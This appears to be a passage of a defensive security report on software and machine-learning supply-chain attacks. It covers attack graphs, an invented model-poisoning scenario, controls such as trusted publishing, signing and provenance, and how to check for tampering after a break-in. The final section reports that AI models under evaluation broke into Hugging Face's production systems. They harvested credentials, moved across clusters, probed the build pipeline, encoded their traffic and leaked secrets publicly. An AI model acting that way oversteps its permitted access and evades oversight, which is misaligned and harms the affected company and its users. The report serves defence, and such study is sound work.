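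A bill of materials also needs protection. If the pipeline generates the list, an intruder who controls the pipeline may be able to change both the list and the product.

### Attack graphs that a computer draws

Security researchers have generated attack graphs automatically for about two decades. Many use MulVAL, a free program that works by logical deduction. *A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage* (2022) lists its four inputs: security knowledge such as a database of known flaws, a description of the systems and their users, the security policy, and rules for reasoning. Each rule defines conditions under which an attacker gains a certain ability. That ability can satisfy the conditions of another rule, and MulVAL keeps applying rules until it has found everything the attacker could reach.

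A rule for the chains in this report might be that if an attacker compromises a machine, and a token stored on it can write to a repository, then the attacker can change that repository.

The original MulVAL had no facts about machine learning. It could show that an attacker could edit a file, but not that the file was training data and that the edit would therefore change a model. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) added facts about datasets, models, training jobs and retraining. One of its poisoning rules has ten conditions, including that the attacker can write to the training data and that the owner keeps retraining the model on it.

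They tested the extension on one simplified network that they had designed to be vulnerable. It had eight components, among them a web server, a store of training data and a server that retrained the model every hour. To keep the graph readable, they considered only one goal, making the model give wrong answers, and two ways of achieving it. The program found one path for each:

- The attacker sends the model many queries and works out an input that it will misread.
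- The attacker breaks into the web server, uses it to reach the data store, alters the training data through a second flaw and waits for the model to retrain.

Bitton and colleagues then scored each path by multiplying its chance of success by its impact. For software flaws, they converted ratings from CVSS, a standard rating system, into chances of 0.71 for an easy attack, 0.61 for a medium one and 0.35 for a hard one. They used the same three values for attacks on the model itself. The first path scored 0.61 × 0.33, or about 0.20, and the second scored 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 × 0.66, or about 0.10. They therefore advised fixing the first path first, even though poisoning does more harm.

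That ranking depends on one disputed value, so the scores are only a rough guide. The paper's printed formula assigns 0.71, not 0.35, to an attack that performs poorly. This looks like a copying mistake, but with 0.71 the two paths would tie at 0.20.

The severity ratings are also a poor fit for attacks that use stolen credentials. Eight experts compared the features of different attacks in pairs, and agreed strongly with one another. Poisoning scored as relatively mild because the attacker needs write access to the training data. The experts considered that access hard to get, but a stolen cloud key can provide it immediately.

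*Finding Software Supply Chain Attack Paths with Logical Attack Graphs* (Soeiro, Robert and Zacchiroli, 2025) extends MulVAL in a way that suits these chains better. Its rules trace a compromise from a machine to its build environment, then to the software it produces. A signing key stored on a compromised machine counts as compromised, and so does any software whose authenticity depends on that key. The same reasoning works for an access token, although the team would have to add the token's scope.

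The researchers tested the rules on a small made-up supply chain and on the 2023 attack on the phone-software company 3CX. In that attack, an employee installed a trading program that attackers had poisoned. The attackers used it to get into 3CX's network and then put malicious code into 3CX's signed application. Finding the complete paths required both the original rules and the new ones, because the attackers alternated between network intrusion and supply-chain tampering. The researchers also published 20 further scenarios, including stolen signing keys.

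The program was fast enough for a medium-sized company. It took 53 seconds to analyse 3,000 machines with 39,000 pieces of software, and 4 hours and 46 minutes for 15,000 machines with 195,000. Describing the supply chain for the program to analyse is likely to take longer, and Soeiro and colleagues plan to automate that step. Their rules cover software but not datasets or model weights, so a team that trains models would need to combine them with something like Bitton's facts.

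AI agents need further rules, because an agent can pass harmful text to another agent or to a tool. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) adds such rules to MulVAL and applies them to two multi-agent systems, a trip planner and an automatic email responder. It also starts a database of language-model weaknesses that records which tools an attack needs and whether it needs read or write permission. These details could help a team whose map begins with a coding agent.

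All these tests show that the programs can represent attacks their makers already had in mind, but none measures how many paths a graph would miss in a working company. *SoK* (2026), a review of attack graphs and intrusion detection, finds that limited or artificial data makes methods across the field hard to validate and compare. A hand-drawn map based on real permissions may therefore be more useful to a small team than an automatic one based on guesses.

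### An invented example with three paths

Suppose malware has infected a developer's laptop at the example company. The company wants to know how likely the intruder is to get a poisoned model released. All the probabilities below are invented, and each assumes the intruder has completed the previous step on that path.

| Path | Step | Invented chance | Evidence for this kind of step |
|---|---|---|---|
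| A | Steal a write token for the model repository | 0.5 | Seen in attacks, for developers' tokens in general |
| A | Push an altered model without review | 0.8 | Shown in research, as far as gaining write access |
| B | Get into the source repository | 0.6 | Seen in attacks |
| B | Obtain a registry login from the build pipeline | 0.5 | Seen in attacks |
| B | Overwrite the tag of the training image | 0.9 | Seen in attacks, on other kinds of image |
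| B | The training job pulls that tag and produces an altered model | 0.8 | Shown in research, in separate parts |
| C | Steal a cloud key | 0.4 | Seen in attacks |
| C | Use the key to edit the training job | 0.7 | Shown in research, as far as gaining access |
| B and C | The altered model passes the release checks | 0.5 | Shown in research |

Path A skips the release checks because the intruder pushes the model straight to the public repository. Paths B and C change the model during training, so it still has to pass the company's release checks.

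If the steps are independent, the chance of completing a path is the product of its steps:

Path A: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40

Path B, before the release checks: 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.216

Path C, before the release checks: 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28

The chance that at least one path works is 1 minus the chance that they all fail. For B and C together, this gives 1 − (0.784 × 0.72), or about 0.436. Half of those altered models pass the release checks, which leaves about 0.218. Combining this with path A in the same way gives 1 − (0.60 × 0.782), or about a 53% chance of a poisoned release.

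The team can now compare possible improvements. Reviewing every push to the model repository lowers that step from 0.8 to 0.1. Pulling the training image by digest lowers the last step of path B, before the checks, from 0.8 to 0.05. Short-lived cloud keys lower the first step of path C from 0.4 to 0.05.

| Change | Path A | Path B or C, after the release checks | Chance of a poisoned release |
|---|---|---|---|
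| None | 40% | 22% | 53% |
| Review of pushes | 5% | 22% | 26% |
| Pinned digests | 40% | 14% | 49% |
| Review, pinned digests and short-lived cloud keys | 5% | 2% | 7% |
| The same three, but the stolen token is an owner's and can switch review off | 40% | 2% | 41% |

Pinning the digest almost closes path B but barely changes the total, because the intruder can still use the other two paths. The company needs to deal with all three, including B, but it would gain more by starting with the model repository.

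No single arrow is on all three paths, but two together cover them: the push to the model repository and the release check. If nobody could push an altered model and no altered model could pass the check, the chance would fall to zero. Perfectly protecting the write token would work as well as blocking the push, since path A needs both the token and the push.

In practice, a control weakens an arrow without removing it. If the company reviews pushes and improves its release check so that only 10% of altered models pass, the total falls to about 9%, nearly as low as with the three controls in the table. But a 90% detection rate would be optimistic for an unknown backdoor, because some detectors performed badly on larger models and unfamiliar triggers. The company may do better with digests and short-lived keys, which it knows how to put in place, even though it would have to weaken more arrows.

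### When one cause affects several steps

The calculation assumes that success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at any other, except that steps within a path must happen in order. This assumption is often false in real intrusions, because one theft can have several effects.

The last row of the table is the clearest case. The 7% figure is based on stealing the token and getting past the review rule being separate obstacles. If the token belongs to an owner who can switch review off, an intruder who steals it can also get past review, and the chance of a poisoned release rises to 41%. LiteLLM's October attacker used an owner's token to remove approval rules.

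The release check may have a similar weakness. If the evaluation code is in the source repository, an intruder on path B can change the check as well as the image. That would raise the total from 53% to about 60% with none of the new controls in place. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends tamper-proof records of evaluation methods and results for this reason.

Shared causes can also make the total smaller. Malware that searches a laptop will often find either all the credentials on it or none. If each outcome has a 50% chance, the average of the three theft figures in the example, the total falls to about 44% because the paths tend to fail together. But if the malware does find the credentials, all three paths open at once and the chance of a poisoned release is about 88%. A team that has discovered a successful theft should plan for the 88% figure.

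To find shared causes, the team can ask who is able to switch off each control on the map and where those people keep their credentials. If the intruder has already reached that place on the same path, the control gives little protection there. The team should also look for any single administrator account, password store or outside tool that appears in several places on the map.

### Better numbers, or none

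A real team could measure some of the probabilities in the example. It could search its laptops for write tokens. If 12 of 40 laptops hold one, a randomly infected laptop has about a 30% chance of holding one. It could also count how many of its job definitions pull images by tag. To check whether the review rule is enforced, an authorised tester could try to push a harmless change with an ordinary developer's token.

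Release checks are harder to measure. The team can run them on models with planted backdoors and count how many models pass, but those backdoors may be easier to find than an attacker's. The same is true of the researchers' own tests of detectors.

Where the team has to guess, a range reflects the uncertainty better than a single number. In the example, the total would rise from 7% to 17% if review stopped only 7 in 10 malicious pushes instead of 9 in 10. When one guess changes the result this much, that guess is the one to test next, and the result should not be reported to management as a precise measure of risk.

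Multiplying chances also assumes that the attacker makes only one attempt. A real attacker can try again, and may look for another path if one is blocked.

Many teams will do better to leave out the numbers and mark each arrow as open, closed or unknown. An arrow is open if the current permissions allow the step. Soeiro's rules treat a signing key on a compromised machine this way. Similarly, Bitton's method gives a likelihood of 1 to any step that doesn't exploit a vulnerability, so it would count the use of a stolen token as certain. Treating every permitted step as open is pessimistic, but it is reasonable for a laptop that has run a credential stealer, because most of the stealers in this report took whatever they found.

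The team counts the open paths on such a map and closes arrows until no open path remains. The team would also have found the problem with the owner's token without estimating anything, because the map would show an arrow from that token to the rule that requires review.

The map needs a date and an owner, because permissions change quickly. LiteLLM had relaxed the approval rule for its releases only days before the October attack. A team should update the map whenever it adds a tool, a publishing route or an automated account, and regularly check it against exported permissions. The team should also limit who can read the map and keep credentials out of it, since an intruder who found the file would know where to look next.

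## Which controls break the chain, and when do they fail?

Defenders can break the chain at the credential, the build or the finished file. Controls on credentials make a stolen key less useful. Controls on the build prevent one compromised account or tool from producing a release. Controls on the finished file let a machine reject a model or image that came from the wrong place. Attackers got past all three types of control in 2026, usually by taking over a trusted identity or finding a route that the control did not cover.

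### Tokens that permit less and expire sooner

If a token has a narrow scope, someone who steals it can change only what the token's job requires, not everything its owner can change. For example, npm has movable names such as "latest", which work like image tags and determine which version most people install. GitHub's *Opt-in dist-tag permissions for npm trusted publishing* (2026) describes a separate permission for pipelines that need to move these names. The permission is off by default, and owners can grant it to a pipeline that can't publish directly. Some projects had previously stored a token just for this task.

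Narrow tokens give little protection if the organisation also has a broad one in a place people overlook, as LiteLLM did in October. Since September 2026, an npm package can also have several publishing configurations, such as one for stable releases and one for test versions, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). Each works independently, so every extra configuration is another possible way in.

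An expiry date limits how long a thief can use a token. GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) announced shorter token lifetimes and the end of npm's older "classic" tokens. Socket reports that the newer tokens last 7 days by default and 90 at most. Expiry helps against a thief who finds an old token in an archive, but it does little against the Shai-Hulud worm, which uses tokens as soon as it steals them.

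### Trusted publishing

Trusted publishing lets a build pipeline release a package without a stored token. npm has offered it since July 2025, and PyPI's version works in much the same way:

1. A maintainer tells the registry which source repository and which workflow file (the pipeline's instructions) may publish the package.
2. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed identity token that names the repository and the workflow.
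3. The registry compares the token with what the maintainer registered.
4. If they match, the registry issues a publishing credential that expires within minutes.

Removing long-lived credentials from pipelines blocks the step that attackers used against LiteLLM in March, when a compromised scanner exposed a stored PyPI token. GitHub (2026) recommends this above any other measure against these attacks.

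But an attacker who can change the source repository may still be able to publish. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) describes how an attacker did this to Red Hat on 1 June 2026, using a maintainer's account to create branches in the company's repositories. Each branch contained a fake workflow file with the same name as the real one, and some branches existed for only about a second. npm accepted the releases, and more than 30 packages went out with a worm that steals credentials.

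GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) said that npm would accept releases only from the workflow a maintainer had authorised. In practice, npm checked the organisation, the repository and the workflow's file name, but not the file's contents or its branch. Red Hat's main branch accepted only reviewed changes, and that protection worked, but the attacker did not need to change the main branch.

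A project can prevent this with a GitHub environment, a named set of rules that can restrict a job to certain branches. The maintainer configures npm to require the environment, and GitHub lets only protected branches use it. BoostSecurity infers from the attack's success that Red Hat had not done this, but it did not see the settings. How the attacker got into the maintainer's account is also unconfirmed, though the leading theory is a credential stealer on a developer's computer.

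Restricting the branch would not have stopped the TanStack attack in May, because the malware ran inside the real release workflow. The workflow skipped its publishing step after tests failed, but the malware published anyway. AppSec Santa (2026) quotes TanStack's explanation that "any code path in the workflow can mint a publish-capable token".

### The npm flaw of October 2026

Trusted publishing on npm also had a flaw, which Bloom Security found and named SlugFest. npm recorded a trusted repository by its name. GitHub also gives every repository a permanent number and includes it in the identity token, but npm ignored the number until someone had published a version from that repository.

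If a maintainer set up trusted publishing, never used it, and later renamed or deleted the repository, the old name could become available. An attacker could then register that name, add a workflow file with the expected name, and receive a credential for publishing the maintainer's package. The method resembles the reuse of abandoned account names on Hugging Face. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Bloom carried out the whole attack on a package and repositories it controlled. The release had a valid provenance attestation, which named the attacker's repository.

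Bloom counted more than 1,500 packages that an attacker could have taken over, but does not know whether any were. Together they had over a million downloads a month, an average of several hundred each, so most were not widely used. Bloom says it left out popular repositories whose names GitHub permanently reserves.

Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub confirmed it three days later. Bloom says GitHub stopped replying after 8 July. On 2 October GitHub announced that a trusted-publishing configuration would expire unless the project used it successfully within 48 hours. The first successful release ties the configuration to the repository's permanent identity. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) reports that npm now also rejects identity tokens from workflows triggered by issue comments.

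A researcher had already reported in February 2025 that attackers could use recycled names this way. One of GitHub's attempts to fix the problem briefly created another weakness. GitHub added an organisation's permanent number to its name with a hyphen, so "acme" with number 123 became "acme-123", but anyone could register an organisation with that name. GitHub disabled the feature about an hour after BoostSecurity reported the mistake, and later replaced the hyphen with an "@" sign.

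### Approval on a physical device

A thief who copies a token can use it from anywhere. A passkey or hardware security key is harder to steal because its secret key normally stays on the device, or in the owner's protected passkey storage, and the owner has to confirm each use. It also resists fake login pages because its response works only for the real website. Datadog Security Labs' *Decoding the recommendations for npm maintainers* therefore recommends this method over one-time codes, which a victim can be tricked into typing on a fake page.

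A second-factor device protects a release only if it has to approve that particular release. At LiteLLM in October, the stolen owner token worked without a further check. With npm's staged publishing, available since May 2026, the pipeline uploads a version, but npm holds it until a maintainer approves it with a second factor. Since September, npm has also scanned each staged version for malware before a maintainer can approve it.

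Staged publishing would have stopped the automated releases in the Red Hat attack, according to BoostSecurity. But projects have to switch it on, and a maintainer can still approve a malicious release that looks routine. TanStack's poisoned versions came from the project's usual workflow after an ordinary change, so a busy maintainer might well have approved them.

An attacker may be able to bypass a maintainer's security key through account recovery, for example by using the maintainer's recovery code. Since June, npm has made high-impact accounts read-only for 72 hours after someone changes the email address or uses a recovery code, which gives the real owner time to react.

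### Separate environments for tests and releases

If a pipeline runs tests, scanners and releases in one environment, a compromised scanner can read the release credentials. Dholakia and Jaff (2026) explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that LiteLLM's pipeline worked this way in March. The Trivy scanner ran in the same environment as the credentials for PyPI, Docker Hub and GitHub's container registry. The attackers are known to have published only Python packages, but the scanner may have been able to read the container image credentials too.

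LiteLLM responded by planning four isolated environments, for unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing. It also deleted about 6,000 old branches to give attackers fewer places to hide changes. Separation keeps a compromised test or scanning tool from reaching the release credential, as long as files passed between environments are checked.

InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) describes how a shared cache was enough to connect TanStack's test and release runs. In June 2026 GitHub made the shared cache read-only for less trusted runs. Its standard step for downloading code now also blocks outsiders' code in the most commonly exploited situations, unless the project overrides the block.

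### Approval by a second person

An intruder with a maintainer's credentials has the same permissions as an insider, so *Hardening GitHub Actions Against Insider Threats* (Zanki, 2026) treats stolen credentials as an insider threat and covers release approvals as well as trusted publishing. Requiring two people to approve each release prevents an intruder with only one stolen account from publishing one.

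How much a second approval helps depends on whether one theft can expose both accounts. If each of two engineers has a 5% chance of having a token stolen this year, and the thefts are independent, the chance that an attacker gets both tokens is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If both tokens are stored in the same pipeline, and that pipeline has a 5% chance of being compromised, the chance is 5% and the second approval adds no protection.

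The October attack on LiteLLM was close to the second case, because the attacker got both engineers' tokens from the company's automated workflows. The owner's token also allowed its user to switch off a review rule. Ideally, removing such a rule would require at least two people, and any attempt would alert people who don't use the compromised account.

Adventures in Nodeland, a blog about the JavaScript platform Node.js, argues that high-impact packages should need a second maintainer's approval. It describes a campaign in which attackers contacted many well-known maintainers and asked them to install fake "review software". A second approval would help if only one of a package's maintainers fell for it. But many packages have only one maintainer, who would need to find someone to share the responsibility.

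### What a provenance attestation proves

On GitHub, creating and checking an SLSA provenance attestation works roughly like this:

1. GitHub starts a pipeline run and issues an identity token that names the repository, workflow, branch and commit.
2. The run builds a file, and a signing program calculates the file's digest.
3. The program creates a temporary pair of keys. Sigstore checks the identity token and issues a short-lived certificate that ties the public key to that workflow.
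4. The program writes a statement containing the digest and the file's origin, and signs it with the private key.
5. Sigstore records the signature in a public log designed to reveal later changes.
6. A user recalculates the file's digest, verifies the signature and compares the stated origin with the expected one.

If somebody alters the file after the build, the digests in step 6 no longer match. Somebody who builds a false version on their own computer can't get the certificate in step 3, because they have no identity token from the real workflow. The attestation therefore proves which pipeline built the file.

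None of these steps checks what the pipeline did. Suppose an intruder adds an instruction that copies malware into the package just before step 2. The signing program calculates the digest of the infected package, and the signature is valid. Every fact in the attestation is also correct, including that the company's pipeline built the package.

The usual origin check covers only the repository, but a stricter one can catch some of these attacks. In the Red Hat case, the attestations recorded the attacker's temporary branches, so a user who accepted only releases from the main branch would have rejected the malicious ones. The malicious Tensorlake release came from the main branch, so a branch check would have missed it, but a reviewer could have found the added files in the source. Reading the source would not have exposed the TanStack malware, because it came from the cache.

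Malware with valid attestations is no longer unusual. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that attackers published ten malicious versions of a code-generation package in August 2026, all with valid provenance. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) describes another case from September.

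Many genuine packages have no attestation. npm creates one automatically only for public packages built from a public repository and published through trusted publishing. Commit's *Half of npm’s Top Packages Don’t Use Trusted Publishing* checked 27 of the most downloaded packages and found that about half did not use it. Users who rejected every package without an attestation would lose many that they need.

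### Signing a model

Model signing applies the same idea to a finished model. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has published a specification for it. The publisher's program calculates a digest of every file in the model's folder, puts the digests in a list and signs the list. The signature is a separate file, so the model doesn't change. A user's program recalculates the digests and checks them against the signed list.

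Signing lets the machines that load a model reject weights uploaded with a stolen model-repository write token. The thief can upload new weights but can't sign them as the publisher, unless the token also gives access to the signing identity. The signed file list can also cover the tokenizer, chat template and loading code, which safetensors and malware scanners don't protect.

The machine that loads the model has to check that the signature is valid and that it comes from the expected signer, because an impostor can sign a fake model with their own key and produce a valid signature. An attacker may also be able to replace a model with an older version that the publisher signed but that has a known flaw. To prevent this, the user has to specify the version as well as the signer.

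Nobody seems to have published a count of how many models carried signatures in 2025 or 2026, so we can't say how often a company that downloads open models could check their signatures, even if its software supported it.

### Signed images and admission checks

Developers can sign container images with Cosign, a Sigstore tool. Dholakia and Jaff chose it after the March attack so that users could detect an image published with stolen registry credentials, or a tag moved after the release. The signature covers the image's digest, so it isn't valid for a different image under the same tag.

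A signature has no effect if nobody checks it. An admission check verifies signatures automatically when a Kubernetes cluster receives a request to start a container. A program looks up the image's digest, verifies the signature and compares the signer with the company's list of trusted signers. If the signature is missing or comes from somebody else, the cluster refuses to start the container, which keeps that image from getting from the registry into a training or serving job.

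A provenance check that required the genuine repository could have stopped the poisoned KICS images in April, because their provenance pointed to an unrelated repository. A rule that accepted any valid provenance would have let the images through. Neither check would have stopped LiteLLM's October release, which the official pipeline had built and signed.

An intruder may also be able to disable the signature check. Administrators can set Kubernetes to start containers even when the checking program doesn't respond, which keeps services running during a fault but lets unsigned images through. An intruder with administrator rights over the cluster can remove the check altogether. A container that passes may still download a poisoned model after it starts, so the model needs its own check.

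### Sentry: checking models and data as they load

A company might check a model when it arrives and then store it for months, during which an intruder could change it. Checking the model's hash before every use would close this gap, but large models take a long time to hash. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report in *Sentry* that hashing GPT2-XL, which has about 1.6 billion weights, takes up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. If the time grows in proportion to model size, a model 40 times as large would take up to about 17 minutes.

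Sentry moves hashing to the GPU, where the model has to go anyway. In conventional hashing, each step depends on the one before, but Sentry splits the data into blocks and hashes many at once. It can then combine the block hashes in a Merkle tree, which repeatedly hashes them in pairs until one digest remains.

The other method is lattice hashing, which adds the blocks' digests together:

Total digest = (h(M₁) + h(M₂) + … + h(Mₖ)) mod q

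Here M₁ to Mₖ are the blocks, h is the hash function, and "mod q" means the remainder after dividing by q. For example, suppose q = 100 and three blocks have digests 37, 81 and 45. They add up to 163, so the total digest is 63. If the owner removes the third block, the new digest is 63 − 45 = 18, and the program doesn't have to hash the other two again. Real digests are far longer, which makes it impractical to find different data with the same total.

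The order of addition doesn't affect the total, which makes it easier to process blocks in parallel but would also hide a change in their order. Sentry therefore includes each block's position in its digest when the order matters. For datasets, Sentry attaches a digest to each item because training programs shuffle the data and may mix items from several providers in one batch.

Sentry was up to 269 times as fast as a processor-based method for models and up to 180 times as fast for datasets. At best, the 26 seconds for GPT2-XL would shrink to about a tenth of a second, but the gain varies with the model and the hashing method. Gan and Ghodsi describe the remaining overhead as small enough to allow a check every time a model loads.

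Sentry is designed to catch an attacker who tampers with a model or dataset on the sharing site, on the way to the user, or in the user's storage. It could catch someone who uses a stolen cloud key to overwrite a signed checkpoint. But Gan and Ghodsi assume that the signer, the user's checking program and the key management system are secure. If an intruder poisons the data before the owner signs it, or changes the training run before the owner signs the model, Sentry will accept the result.

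Sentry checks the weights once they are in the GPU's memory, which is too late to stop a pickle file from running code when a program loads it. The tokenizer and chat template don't normally go to the GPU, so they need a separate signature.

### Would signing stop most tampering?

Supporters of signing and provenance point out that many attacks work because nobody checks where a file came from. Gan and Ghodsi blame missing authenticity checks for several kinds of attack on machine-learning systems. Commit calls trusted publishing the most effective defence against theft of publishing credentials.

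Sceptics reply that these controls change which credential attackers try to steal. If a pipeline's identity can publish a package, an attacker will try to steal a credential that controls the pipeline. The researcher Adnan Khan, quoted by BoostSecurity, said that trusted publishing "just turns GitHub PATs into the new npm token". A PAT (personal access token) gives its holder some or all of a user's access to GitHub. After the theft, the attacker's release is signed, which makes it look more trustworthy than an unsigned one.

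Each side is right about different attacks:

| Attack | Would a check of signatures or provenance have stopped it? |
|---|---|
| Hadad's replacement of a model during upload | Yes, if the owner had signed the model first and the cloud service had checked it |
| KICS images pushed with a stolen login | Yes, if users had accepted only images from the genuine repository |
| LiteLLM packages uploaded with a stolen token in March | Yes, if LiteLLM had published attestations and users had required them |
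| Red Hat packages | Only if the check had included the branch |
| TanStack packages | No, because the real workflow built them |
| LiteLLM's October release | No, because the official pipeline built and signed it |
| Poisoned training data | Not if the poison was there before the owner signed |

Signing helps against attackers who can reach only the place where a file is stored, as its supporters argue. That covers many of the thefts that matter for machine learning, including stolen write tokens for model repositories, registry logins and storage bucket keys. But sceptics are right that signing doesn't stop attackers who control the source repository, the pipeline or the signer. The ByteDance intern probably belongs in this group. Gan and Ghodsi list that case among the attacks authentication could have prevented, but someone who is allowed to change a training run can do so before anybody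 signs the model.

Signing forces an attacker to take over the pipeline, which usually requires more steps and leaves more traces than uploading a file. LiteLLM's March attackers needed only one PyPI token, while the October attacker had to combine several credentials and disable a review rule. The October attack still succeeded, so the credentials that control the pipeline need at least as much protection as the old publishing tokens did.

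### Controls that don't depend on who signed

Some controls work even when the signature is valid. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating packages, now waits until a new version is at least three days old before proposing it, although it still proposes security fixes immediately. Both sets of malicious LiteLLM packages disappeared from PyPI within three hours, so a three-day wait would have avoided them. The wait works only if somebody else finds the malware in time, but security companies that scan new releases often find it within minutes or hours.

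GitHub has also announced that npm version 12 will stop running installation scripts unless the user approves them. This removes the quickest way for an npm package to steal credentials. It does not protect against malware that runs when a program uses the package, or against malicious packages in other languages.

Neither control helps much if a coding agent installs packages directly and approves their scripts. Bloom estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and close to 350 on a developer's. Bloom sells protection against this kind of risk, and its figures come from its own customers, so other companies' numbers may be quite different. *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) reports that Bloom blocked one customer's agent from installing a package exposed by the npm flaw. A company can apply the waiting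 period to both people and agents by making them install packages through an internal registry that holds back new versions.

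## After a break-in, how can an organisation check what was altered?

When an intruder has had write access to an organisation's systems, the organisation has to find out whether the intruder changed anything. Hugging Face had to do this in July 2026, after an intruder got into its production systems. The intruder proved to be a group of OpenAI models under evaluation.

### What the intruder reached at Hugging Face

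Hugging Face published a detailed account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. The extract in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) describes how the intrusion began with malicious datasets. When one of Hugging Face's data-processing workers read them, it returned files from its own machine, including credentials, and later ran the intruder's code.

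The intruder then collected cloud and cluster credentials and moved into several internal clusters. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026), which quotes the timeline closely, reports that one stored object contained 136 keys. One belonged to an internal service that Hugging Face had given the same administrator credential on many clusters, and the intruder used it to reach most of them. OpenAI's technical report lists administrator-level access to only one cluster, plus a container with broad privileges in another. Hugging Face has the clusters' logs, so its higher count is probably more accurate.

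The intruder also reached Hugging Face's source code. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, it obtained tokens that let it change code and open pull requests, and it opened a pull request to test the build pipeline. Delinea says the pipeline's rules blocked the attack. OpenAI reports its models also downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face's replay of the incident contains 17,613 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. Most failed, and the intruder was inside the company's infrastructure for about two and a half of those days. Delinea calculates that only 271 actions belonged to the phases that reached internal systems. Investigators had to find those actions among the thousands of others, then work out which had changed something.

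A successful request may not have changed anything. A Hugging Face employee told Forlini that the intruder made every destructive cloud request as a dry run, which tests whether a request would work without carrying it out (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

### How Hugging Face checked for changes

In its first statement, on 16 July, Hugging Face said its container images and published packages were "verified clean". For public models, datasets and Spaces, it said only that it had found "no evidence of tampering". The first claim is stronger because, according to noze, the company compared the images and packages with their expected digests. The table lists this check with others that noze and Delinea describe.

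| What Hugging Face checked | What it found | What the finding depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Published images and packages | They matched the expected digests | The intruder could not change the list of expected digests |
| Source repositories | No unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes | The repositories' records are complete |
| The dataset service's internal database | No changes made from the compromised machines | The audit log is complete, and the intruder did not connect from elsewhere |
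| The Hub's main production database | The intruder's connection attempts failed | The intruder had no other route to it |

The last row is useful evidence that the public models weren't altered, because an intruder who cannot reach the Hub's main database has fewer ways to change a model without leaving an ordinary commit. It doesn't rule out a change made with a stolen user token, which would look like the owner's work.

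*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* calls Hugging Face's findings "bounded findings" because they cover only the systems and records the company examined. It recommends reporting access, modification and publication separately. The intruder had write access to Hugging Face's source code, but the company found no unauthorised change that it had published.

Hugging Face used outside forensic specialists, but noze points out that nobody independent has published a confirmation of its findings.

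### Why "no evidence of tampering" is not proof

A search that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would probably have found a change. Suppose investigators think there is a 10% chance that an intruder altered a model. If they then search for changes and find none, the remaining chance is:

p × (1 − d) / (p × (1 − d) + 1 − p)

Here p is the chance, before the search, that something was altered, and d is the chance that the search would detect a real change. If p is 10% and the search finds nothing, poor logs that give a d of 10% only lower the chance to about 9%. If d is 50%, the chance falls to about 5%, and if d is 95%, to about 0.6%. A comparison with a trustworthy digest brings d close to 100%.

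Hugging Face's investigation shows why d can be hard to estimate. The figure of about 17,600 covers only the actions the company could recover, partly from logs on an outside machine that the intruder used as a base. The intruder had also encoded much of its traffic. According to Delinea, the company found about four times as many stolen secrets once it worked out the encoding.

The intruder also left stolen files in public repositories on the Hub. HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) analysed 510 files from two of these repositories, uploaded in under nine hours. The files included a working AWS credential, a registry token and a database credential with no expiry date. Anyone who found the repositories could have copied these credentials. HiddenLayer does not report that anyone did, but a second thief's actions would not appear in the first intruder's logs. Investigators therefore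 need to look for every use of each exposed credential, from any address, until it stopped working.

HiddenLayer also found signs that the intruder had changed a container image, but could not determine why. This is consistent with Hugging Face's result, which concerned published images. Companies also run images they never publish, and those need the same check.

Several kinds of record would turn "no evidence" into something closer to proof, if the organisation started keeping them before the break-in:

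- A digest of every image, package, model file, dataset and checkpoint, saved when the file was made. The list should be in a separate account where the build pipeline can add entries but not change them.
- A log of every write to stored files, which AWS and Google Cloud customers generally have to switch on.
- Copies of all audit logs in an account that the production systems' administrators cannot alter.
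- Old versions of stored files, protected from deletion for a fixed period.
- A history of moved tags and deleted branches, since an attacker may need a branch for only a second.

### Checking images and packages

The check should cover everything that was in the registry at any time during the intrusion, including versions that somebody has since removed:

1. List each package version and image, and every image that each tag pointed to.
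2. Compare their digests with the separate list. The digest that the registry displays is not enough, because a registry calculates it from whatever file it now holds.
3. Treat anything built during the intrusion as suspect even if its digest matches.
4. Review the source code for those builds, then rebuild them on a clean machine from the approved commit, with trusted base images and packages and an empty cache.
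5. Publish the rebuilt versions under new version numbers, and delete old copies from build machines and mirrors.

A rebuilt container image often has a different digest from the original even if nobody tampered with either, because builds can record the time or store files in a different order. Projects with reproducible builds, which produce identical files from identical source, can check an image by rebuilding it and comparing the digests. Other teams can compare the two versions file by file, but replacing the suspect version is usually quicker.

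Rebuilding on a clean machine doesn't help if the source, base image or compiler is compromised, because the new version will contain the same malware.

### Checking models

A team should check a model's files without loading them, in case one is a malicious pickle file. The team calculates a digest of each file and compares it with the digest stored before the intrusion. It has to check the tokenizer, configuration, chat template and loading code as well as the weights.

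If the team kept no digests, it may be able to find them elsewhere. A customer who downloaded the model earlier may still have a copy, and a serving system's settings may record the commit it was using. A signed file list also works, provided the intruder could not use the signing key. Several matching copies from unrelated users are better evidence than one, although all of them could have been downloaded after the change.

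Teams often convert models to another format or store the weights with fewer digits to save memory. The converted file has a new digest, which can't show whether the file came from the right original. The team can verify the original and repeat the conversion on a clean machine.

If no trusted copy or digest of the model exists, testing its behaviour may reveal crude damage. Testing can't show that the model is unaltered, because the available detectors miss some backdoors.

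### Checking training runs

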